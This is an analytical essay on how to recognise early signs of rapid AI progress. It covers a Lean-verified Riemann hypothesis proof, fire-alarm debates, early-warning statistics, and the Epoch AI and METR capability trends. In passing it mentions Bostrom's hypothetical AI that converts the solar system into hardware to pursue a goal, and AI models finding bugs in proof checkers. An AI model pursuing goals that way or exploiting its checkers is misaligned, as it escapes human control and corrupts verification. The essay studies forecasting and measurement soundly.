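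1. The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported such a statement sixteen months before the release.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it without errors.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them the same.
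4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The MIT mathematician Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a timed log on the day of release. All 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC. The checker nanoda accepted the complete proof at 19:05, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it at 21:19. Sutherland also found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. The files also included a proof of the generalised hypothesis, but only for the family of Dirichlet L-functions.

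These checks were less independent than their number suggests. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Anthropic's Claude Code. AI models had also become good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, according to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*. But two of the checkers that accepted the files, nanoda and lean4lean, existed before con-leche. To pass, a false proof would have had to exploit a flaw in each of them and in Lean's own checker. Anyone with a large enough computer could also download the file and repeat the test, which was never possible with the cells in Utah.

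The checks took about a day, although the Hindustan Times had expected them to take weeks in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The other forms of recognition took much longer.

| Stage | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Release | 20 November |
| Machine checks by outsiders | Began on 20 November; several complete that day |
| Certification by the Lean and Mathlib communities | 21 November |
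| Human understanding | Partial |
| Publication in a journal | No complete readable account published |
| Clay Institute's decision | None |

Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). But by 22 November, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had released a draft explanation (unwire.hk, 2026, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*). A week later, Datta (2026) reported in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team had compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length.

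Understanding an AI's proof does not always take years. OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October 2026. Human experts had understood it by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) thirteen days later.

A rival proof went through the stages in nearly the opposite order. Within hours of Alpöge's release, mathematicians learned of a 900-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Masullo understood his argument, but nobody had fully checked it. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, called it credible and without major gaps, according to a press report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Conrad found it "completely outrageous" to release a proof like Alpöge's, which computers had fully checked but nobody understood.

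The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it could not award a prize before December 2028. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and the institute had not decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. This hesitation is only weak evidence against the proof, because the institute also has to decide who deserves credit, which no proof checker can settle.

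### When machines succeed and the standard changes

Once a machine can do something, people often conclude that it never required much intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. If the standard always moves this way, no achievement can count as crossing a threshold.

People are sometimes right to revise a test after a machine passes it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could do almost nothing else. Its win showed that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence, so people had good reason to stop treating the game as a sign of it.

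Mathematics may turn out to be similar. The mathematician Alain Connes said in 2000 that the Clay Institute's problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. He was wrong, but it doesn't follow that solving them requires broad intelligence. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that systems might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. This is a reasonable ground for caution because researchers can test it by giving the same systems other kinds of work.

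Other objections shift the question from what the AI did to how it did it, or to whether people understand the result. Eugenia Cheng, a mathematician, compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. In her comparison, the helicopter still reaches the top. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. Mathematicians raised similar complaints in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, so nobody invented this standard to exclude Claude. But under it, the same argument could become a proof in 2027 because people had studied it, even though the machine had done nothing more. That makes the standard a poor way to date an AI capability, although it is a sensible way to judge whether mathematicians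 have gained understanding.

### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would make it socially acceptable to say that human-level AI was near. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Someone reported it in 38% of the groups of three students. Of the students placed with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

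Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm mainly lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and that it is only weak evidence of a fire. He expected no equivalent for AI, and did not think experts' sense of how far off a breakthrough is would serve as one. For example, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and Fermi thought in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, three years before he produced one.

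Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that fire alarms do provide evidence of fire, and that people often ignore them anyway. The students may not have feared embarrassment, since their two companions' calm was some evidence that the smoke was harmless. She argued that people can respond to a danger as evidence accumulates, without a single signal that makes it socially acceptable to act.

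Evidence about public opinion in 2025 mostly supported Grace's view. The Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. In October the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined tens of thousands of people in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be safe. Heads of AI companies were declaring that the singularity had begun, so people could say powerful AI was near without seeming like cranks, although no single event had made the view respectable.

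In early 2025, people disagreed about how AI would advance and how much to worry about its safety. In a survey published that March by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI. In February, US vice-president JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

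The Riemann proof came closer to being an alarm. Yudkowsky called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The best-known example is weaker than his description suggests, because it concerns what a machine might do in pursuit of a goal, not what a successful proof would reveal about its abilities. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

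The result surprised people. Superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of this one. But mathematicians had been changing their minds for months. In May, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) described them as starting to realise that AI could radically alter their profession. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports that Bridson also compared mathematics to a canary for science and society as a whole.

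Grace's account therefore fits people's beliefs better, since evidence changed many minds without an alarm. Yudkowsky was right that even a spectacular result would not produce agreement about how close human-level AI was, but it is harder to tell whether he was right about the reason. Everyone in the smoke-filled room would have wanted to leave if they had known there was a fire, whereas people who agree about what AI can do still want different things from it. Their failure to act together therefore does not show that they are waiting for one another.

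## Which signs give early warning?

The Riemann proof changed minds only after a machine had found it. Preparing for a transition requires a leading indicator, a measurement that tends to change before the transition does. Most candidates are much worse than the foil readings that guided Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago.

### What made Fermi's readings so good

The readings rose because neutrons were multiplying, and the same multiplication would eventually sustain the reaction. An indicator without a causal link like this can track a transition for years by coincidence and then stop tracking it. The readings also gave Fermi's group a few layers' notice, which was plenty because they only had to slide in strips of cadmium. A government that takes two years to pass a law needs a much earlier sign.

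Fermi knew in advance what value to look for, since his ratio had to fall to zero at the threshold. When people don't choose a value beforehand, they can decide later that whatever they saw was the sign. Fermi's team also had nothing to gain from a flattering reading, whereas an AI company gains from a high score on a well-known test and can raise that score by training its model on similar questions. The score then becomes a worse guide to what the model can do on other tasks.

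A good indicator must also avoid false alarms. In 1966 the economist Paul Samuelson joked that the stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions, because share prices had also fallen when no recession followed.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a transition has a 5% chance of happening this year, and a certain sign appears in 80% of years with a transition and 10% of years without one. In 1,000 years like this one, there would be 50 transitions, and the sign would appear before 40 of them. It would also appear in 95 of the 950 other years. Only 40 of the 135 years with the sign would have a transition, so seeing the sign raises the chance from 5% to about 30%.

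The result depends heavily on the starting estimate.

| Chance before looking | Chance if the sign appears | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

Two people who agree on how strong a sign is as evidence can therefore still disagree about whether a transition is coming. If one starts with an estimate of 1% and the other with 50%, seeing the sign raises their estimates to 7% and 89%.

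When transitions are rare, reducing false alarms improves a sign's reliability more than catching every transition does. If the sign appeared before all 50 transitions, the share of warnings followed by a transition would rise only from 30% to 34%. If it appeared in 1% of the quiet years instead of 10%, that share would rise to 81%. Watching more signs makes false alarms more common. Someone who watches twenty independent signs, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, has an 88% chance of seeing at least one in a year when nothing happens.

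A 30% chance can still be worth acting on. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth buying at 30% but not at 5%. The larger difficulty is estimating the 80% and the 10%. Weather forecasters can check their signs against records of thousands of past days, but no such record exists for singularities.

### Critical slowing down

The best-developed theory of early warning comes mainly from ecology. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews the theory's successes and failures and cites a 2009 paper by Marten Scheffer and others as foundational. A marble in a bowl illustrates the idea. When nudged, it rolls back to the bottom. If the bowl slowly becomes shallower, the marble takes longer to return after each nudge, well before the bowl is flat enough for it to roll away. Ecologists call this effect critical slowing down. It is attractive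 because an observer could detect it without knowing what is flattening the bowl.

The simplest equation for this kind of tipping point appears in Boettiger and Hastings (2012), *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*:

dx/dt = r − x²

Here x is the state of the system on some scale, and r is a condition that slowly gets worse. While r is positive, the system can rest at x = √r, because there the right-hand side is zero. To see how it recovers from a small disturbance u, put x = √r + u into the equation:

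du/dt = −2√r·u − u²

When u is small, u² is much smaller, so the disturbance dies away at a rate of 2√r. That rate falls to zero as r does. Once r is negative, there is no resting state, and x falls without limit.

If small random disturbances keep arriving, slower recovery has two measurable effects. The variance, or how widely the readings scatter, rises because disturbances accumulate. The autocorrelation, here the correlation between one reading and the next, also rises, because less of each disturbance dies away between readings.

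| r | Resting state | Time for a disturbance to halve | Variance, relative to r = 1 | Correlation between readings one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 10 | 0.82 |

Fermi saw a similar effect at Chicago, where the neutron intensity changed more slowly near the threshold.

Biologists have found critical slowing down in living systems too. In laboratory experiments, yeast and cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as they approached collapse. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports a test on a whole lake. Researchers added top predators over three years to destabilise the food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared after the food web had begun to reorganise, but more than a year before it had finished.

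### When the theory fails

The warning appears only if the resting state weakens gradually and whatever is weakening it changes slowly. A sudden increase in fishing can push a healthy fish population past its threshold with no slowing down beforehand. Observers also need many evenly spaced readings. If they fill gaps by interpolation, they make neighbouring readings look more alike, which creates part of the signal they are looking for.

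Some tipping points occur without a prior rise in variance or autocorrelation, even when conditions change slowly. Boettiger and colleagues describe a simulated food chain in which slightly more random variation in the environment wiped out the top predator, with no earlier change in the variance of the populations. In another model the variance fell as the collapse approached. Variance and autocorrelation can also rise during a smooth change with no tipping point.

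Searching through history can make the signs look more reliable than they are, as Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They simulated 1,000 populations that would die out if they fell below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 of the populations collapsed by chance. Many of those 266 showed rising variance or autocorrelation just before they collapsed. A population that crosses the threshold by chance has to cross it quickly, through a run of losses that makes successive readings resemble each other.

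The title refers to a Californian case from 1968. Prosecutors argued that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1-in-12-million chance of matching a victim's description. In a city of millions, several people might match, so the figure did not give the chance that the accused was innocent. Studying only systems that collapsed leads to the same confusion. It can show what share of collapses came after the sign, the 80% in the example above, but not what share of systems with the sign go on to collapse, because that also depends on the systems that showed the sign and survived.

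Eager backers and confident experts are weak early signs of a technological transition, because they often preceded successful technologies but also preceded failures such as cold fusion. Histories of invention that cover only the successes can make these signs look more reliable than they are.

Boettiger and Hastings did better when they fitted an equation for a system nearing a tipping point. This method gave no false alarms in the 266 cases, though they warned that it could still do so. It also requires knowing roughly which equation applies.

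Technological change fits the theory badly. The abilities of AI systems have no resting level to which they return after a disturbance, so there is no recovery time to measure. The theory also assumes that the underlying conditions change slowly, but the money and computing power behind AI have grown quickly. AI has only one history, with a limited number of major releases each year, whereas Boettiger and Hastings had 500 readings from before each collapse. The theory might work better for things that AI disturbs, such as the labour market. If workers who lost their jobs took longer to find new ones after each successive round of layoffs, the market would be recovering more slowly, although AI would be only one possible cause.

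### The signs Vinge listed

Vernor Vinge used judgement rather than statistics to describe what people would notice as the singularity approached. The table combines signs from his 1993 essay with developments he pointed to in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Signs of the Singularity*.

| Sign | Listed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation reaches higher- and higher-level jobs | 1993 | Appeared: AI systems write software and prove theorems |
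| True technological unemployment | 1993 | Had not appeared across the economy |
| Radical ideas become commonplace faster | 1993 | No agreed measure |
| Writers and artists struggle to imagine anything spectacular | 1993 | No agreed measure |
| Computer hardware keeps improving | 2008 | Appeared |
| Fewer tasks remain that only people can do | 2008 | Appeared, mainly for work done on computers |
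| Displays overlay search results and calculations on what the user sees | 2008 | Products on sale, but not in general use |
| Drugs for intellect become a bigger problem than drugs for athletes | 2008 | Had not appeared |

The signs that have appeared are less informative than they look. One of them, the automation of higher-level jobs, was already under way in 1993, when Vinge gave programs for algebra and engineering design as examples. He didn't say how high-level a job had to be to count, so an observer could have reported this sign in almost any decade since the invention of the computer.

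In the original version of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) recalled that his ideas once took decades to enter the culture and now seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. His most famous idea took much longer. He first used "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence on a conference panel in 1982, and the heads of AI companies began to announce it in 2025.

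Vinge also listed signs that the singularity was not coming, which few enthusiasts have done. In 1993 he wrote that if the brain proved far more powerful than most researchers thought, hardware performance might begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), he described another way hardware progress could stall. Large software projects would fail more and more spectacularly, so demand for better hardware would fall and manufacturers would stop improving it.

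Both warnings seemed to come true around 2005. The clock speed of ordinary processors stopped rising much, and the FBI abandoned a case-management system after spending about $170 million on it. But chip makers put more processors on each chip, and AI companies later bought highly parallel chips in enormous numbers. Large software projects continued to fail, as they had for decades, but this did not reduce the demand for hardware. Anyone who measured hardware progress by clock speed would have wrongly concluded that no transition was coming.

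Vinge's signs are useful only if the approach is gradual. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his description of an experiment that succeeds and transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the Internet within minutes in 2003. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, compared the precursors of such a takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. If he was right, the absence of signs would offer little reassurance. If the sign in the earlier example appeared before only 20% of transitions instead of 80%, not seeing it would reduce the chance of a transition from 5% to 4.5%.

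The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, expected gradual change rather than a single event. He named four abilities that a truly general AI would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. These are easier to check than Vinge's signs because each can be compared with what a child of that age can do. AI systems clearly meet the language standard. Dexterity is harder to judge. Robots have tied shoelaces and folded laundry in demonstrations, but a six-year-old can also handle objects that nobody has prepared her for.

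### Canary capabilities

Brooks gave four requirements without saying which others might follow once machines met one of them. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone suggested a way to work this out in *Artificial Canaries* (2021), whose title refers to the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. Their method has three steps:

1. Experts name the capabilities that a particular kind of AI would need.
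2. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each capability to any others that it would help to make possible.
3. Observers watch the capabilities with the most outgoing arrows, because progress on one of these could soon lead to progress on many others.

One of the two examples was progress towards AI that can do most human work. Flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations, was among the well-connected capabilities because many kinds of learning seemed to depend on it.

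An advance is more worth watching if other capabilities depend on it than if it is merely famous. A memory that let a system learn on the job, for example, would matter for both an oncologist's work and an engineer's. People called the Riemann hypothesis a canary because it was the best-known problem in mathematics, but no other capability depends on having proved it.

The diagram is only as reliable as the experts' opinions, though, and experts have been wrong about such dependencies before. Douglas Hofstadter thought a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess. Engineers can also work around a missing capability. A system that keeps written notes may manage a long project without the kind of memory the experts had in mind, and the canary would then give no warning. There is also no agreed test for flexible memory, so someone would have to choose a test and a passing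 score before the capability could serve as an indicator.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed his own canaries in 2020, including self-driving cars and AI doctors. In his 2010 notes, Vinge had also named self-driving cars as something to watch. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities. It is hard to say what their arrival warned of, because self-driving cars do not make many other capabilities possible. A diagram like those Cremer and Whittlestone proposed might have shown this in advance.

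### Alert thresholds and other recent proposals

By 2025, some AI companies were using early-warning tests. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company sets an alert threshold below each level to give itself time to prepare. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for one of the cyberattack levels. The company said that a revised model might reach the level itself within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

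These alerts meet several of the requirements that Fermi's readings met. They have a plausible causal link to the danger, and the company chooses the threshold before it tests the model. But the company also designs and runs the tests and bears the consequences if a model triggers an alert, which gives it a reason to set the threshold high. The record is too short to give a false-alarm rate. When Google reported on Gemini 3 Pro that November, it judged that the model had still not reached the level, which is consistent with either an early warning or a false one.

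Other proposals from 2025 and 2026 track how long a task AI systems can complete, or how much AI research the systems do. Researchers can measure both repeatedly, which is an advantage over Vinge's signs, but they cannot yet check these measures against the kind of transition the measures are meant to predict.

Researchers can assess a possible early sign by asking people how much they expect it to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a study published in 2024, with one group who thought AI might well cause a catastrophe this century and another who thought it very unlikely. Participants estimated how their views would shift if various events happened by 2030. Even the most informative event would, on average, have narrowed the gap between the groups only slightly. Some of the disagreement was about the longer term, which no event by 2030 could settle.

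Smaller transitions offer a more direct test. AI systems have acquired many abilities since 2020, and researchers could check whether a proposed indicator changed before each of them. They would also have to count the times it changed and no new ability followed. If they examined only the cases where one did, they would repeat the mistake that Boettiger and Hastings found in studies of past collapses.

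## How can a real change of pace be told from noise and measurement effects?

Most measures of AI ability rise nearly all the time, so one more rise is weak evidence that a transition is under way. A lasting change in how fast they rise, larger than noise can explain, would be better evidence. The date of such a change is called a trend break. It is easy to see a trend break where none exists, because scores vary even when progress is steady, and because researchers keep changing the tests.

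### One line or two

To test for a real change of pace in a quantity that grows exponentially, researchers usually take its logarithm first, so that a constant growth rate becomes a straight line.

1. Fit one straight line to the whole series and add up the squared distances between the line and the points.
2. Pick a date, fit one line before it and another after it, and add up the squared distances again. Two lines always fit at least as well as one.
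3. Ask whether the fit improved by more than chance would explain. Two common yardsticks, AIC and BIC, do this by adding a penalty for every extra number the fit has to estimate.
4. If nobody named the date in advance, correct for having searched for it.

People often skip the fourth step. Someone who tries every date and keeps the best one will usually find a bend, even if the pace never changed. The risk of finding a false bend depends on the series, because neighbouring dates share most of their data. Researchers can estimate it by simulating thousands of series that have the same noise but no break, and running the same search on each. Adding a break should improve the fit to the real data by more than it does in nearly all the simulations.

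### The 2024 bend in Epoch AI's index

No single test can track AI for long, because models soon score close to 100% on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 tests into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows

score = σ(α·(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that test respond to capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then looks for the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

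Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a break in the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It used only the 17 models that had set a new record and tried 5,000 possible break dates, of which 8 April 2024 fit best. The index rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it. Epoch AI's summary calls this a 90% acceleration, though these two rates give about 85%.

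The two-line fit beat the single line even after being penalised for its extra parameters, including the break date. AIC favoured it by 13.5 to 1 and BIC by about 6 to 1. Epoch AI then drew 2,000 random samples from its data, and the two-line fit scored better in 90% of them on AIC and in about 80% on BIC. The bend therefore doesn't depend on one or two unusual models. But the samples all came from data that contained the bend, so they cannot show how often the search would find one in a straight trend.

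Epoch AI's 90% intervals put the speed-up in AI progress between 1.3 and 3.1 times and its date between March 2023 and August 2024. The claim that progress sped up around then is much better supported than the claim that its pace nearly doubled in April 2024.

The likely cause of the faster progress is the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released them in September 2024, after the best-fitting date for the change. The fitting method may explain the gap, because Epoch AI required its two lines to meet. If progress jumped in September and then continued at the faster rate, the best-fitting bend would fall before the jump. With these slopes, a jump of three points is enough to move the bend five months earlier.

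The scale could also produce a bend. *General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI, argues that distances on the index depend on modelling assumptions, much as the step from an IQ of 115 to 130 may not equal the step from 85 to 100. If the same gain in ability earned more points above 130 than below it, steady progress would seem to accelerate once models passed 130. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the record-setting models since September 2024. A distorted scale should have made both groups seem to speed up, because some models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4.5 at 137, also passed 130.

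Old scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates the index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in the 2025 analysis but 122 on a November 2026 chart of the same index by the website Globaia, though the model had not changed. The revision nearly doubles the measured pace between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 3.3 to 6.3 points a year, which makes the later acceleration look smaller.

The original analysis did not consider whether growth had sped up smoothly rather than at a break. Epoch AI's later *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves, including a hyperbolic one, by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best. Accurate prediction of left-out data is better evidence than a close fit to known data, because a curve that merely follows the noise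 predicts new points badly.

### How long a change takes to stand out

Epoch AI analysed the 2024 bend with more than a year of later data. To see how soon observers could have detected it, suppose that a score has risen by 15 points a year for so long that everyone knows the rate. Each reading is off by about 2 points, independently of the others, and a new one arrives every two months. The pace then changes, and observers fit a line to the readings from that moment on. The standard error of its slope, a measure of how far chance is likely to move it, is

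2/√Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the date of each reading in years and t̄ is the average date. After half a year there are four readings, the sum is 0.139 and the standard error is 5.4 points a year. If the pace has doubled to 30, the slope has risen by 15, or 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference that large about once in 200 tries.

| Months since the change | Readings | Standard error (points a year) | Pace doubles to 30 | Pace rises to 20 |
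|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 7 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 18 | 10 | 1.3 | 11.4 | 3.8 |

The last two columns show the typical size of the change, measured in standard errors. A common convention is that 2 standard errors are enough to distinguish a change from noise. A doubling typically reaches that level after about half a year, and a rise from 15 to 20 after about a year. Waiting helps because it adds readings and extends the period they cover.

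These delays are underestimates, because the observers knew when to start the new line. In practice they have to check every new reading without knowing whether a change has begun, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Statisticians call this sequential detection. In the best-known method, which E. S. Page published in 1954, the observer keeps a running total. Each new reading adds the amount by which it exceeds the expected value, minus a small allowance. If the total falls below zero, the observer resets it to zero. Noise mostly cancels out, but a real change keeps adding to the total until it reaches an alarm level.

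The table applies Page's method to a monthly measurement with a standard deviation of 1. The change raises the measurement's average by 1, and the allowance is 0.5.

| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 years | 6 months |
| 4 | 28 years | 8 months |
| 5 | 78 years | 10 months |

Each extra two months of delay cuts the rate of false alarms by nearly two-thirds. No setting eliminates both delay and false alarms, so the right one depends on whether a late warning or a false one would do more harm.

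Ho and colleagues tested how soon their method would detect an acceleration. They generated artificial scores in which capability suddenly began to grow two, four or eight times faster. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, and a quadrupling only slightly sooner. The amount of noise affected detection time much more. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

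The method detected accelerations quickly, but it also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated scores with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise an initial 20% probability of one to only 40%. In the real data, it estimated that progress became 1.95 times faster in April 2024, just short of the factor of two the researchers had chosen as the trigger for an alarm. They called the method ad hoc and suggested borrowing from sequential testing. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that real accelerations may be gradual, with no single break to find.

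### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a measure with a more natural unit: the time a task takes a skilled person. The 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and a model may finish much faster than a person would.

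To measure a model's time horizon, METR first times people with the relevant skills on a set of tasks, mostly in software. The model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the time people took, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

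METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave different doubling times for the best models' horizon depending on the trend's starting year. The last column shows the horizon that two years of growth at each rate would give, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

| Trend begins | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 70 hours |
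| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 250 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1,600 hours |

The first forecast is less than two working weeks, and the last is about nine months of full-time work. A later starting year captures a recent acceleration better, but it leaves fewer models to fit and makes it easier to choose the year that gives the most striking answer. The 2025 paper suggested that growth might have accelerated in 2024, but a forum post also titled *METR Time Horizons* points out that this suggestion rested on six data points. Later models also fit the faster pace, and they were a fairer test because nobody had used them to choose the starting year.

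In January 2026, METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228. On the old test, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes, which implies a doubling every 187 days between their releases. On the new test, the horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, which implies a doubling every 148 days. The models and their release dates were the same, so the change of test alone made progress look about a quarter faster. METR noted that most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, which were wide.

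By spring 2026 the best models had reached a time horizon of about 17 hours, but METR warned that even the larger test was unreliable above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. To locate the point where a model starts to fail half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it. With five tasks, one lucky success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. The uncertainty was already growing in 2025, when METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks ran from under two hours to more than twenty. The measure could therefore fail to show whether a model was improving rapidly or hardly at all.

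The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR acknowledges that they have clear instructions and that a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards of success. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. A faster doubling time is therefore evidence about well-specified software work, and the pace in other kinds of work has to be measured separately.

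### Did the pace change again in late 2025?

In November 2026, METR reported a second possible break after examining internal data at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses scores for released and unreleased models on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Those scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since, according to Globaia. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's ratio of the two rates as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

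The numbers are close to those of the worked example. After a year, a doubling should be easy to distinguish from noise, and METR's interval excludes an unchanged pace. But the change may have been a single jump, which would also make a fitted line steeper. In the example, a jump of 12 points halfway through the year would give a slope of about 30 points a year even if the pace stayed at 15 before and after it. If the pace has really doubled, new models should keep gaining about 30 points a year rather than 15, and readings as precise as those in the example would show within another half-year whether they did.

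The result also depends on which models are included. thezvi writes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 before the newest internal models were available. Unreleased models enter the series earlier than they would if researchers waited for their release, so including them only at the recent end would steepen the line even if the pace hadn't changed. A fair comparison needs them throughout. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

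When METR added other companies' models, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. If Anthropic had been behind its rivals in 2025, part of its speed-up came from catching up, and 1.4 is the better estimate for the field. If the rivals' earlier models owed more of their scores to training aimed at these tests, 1.4 is too low.

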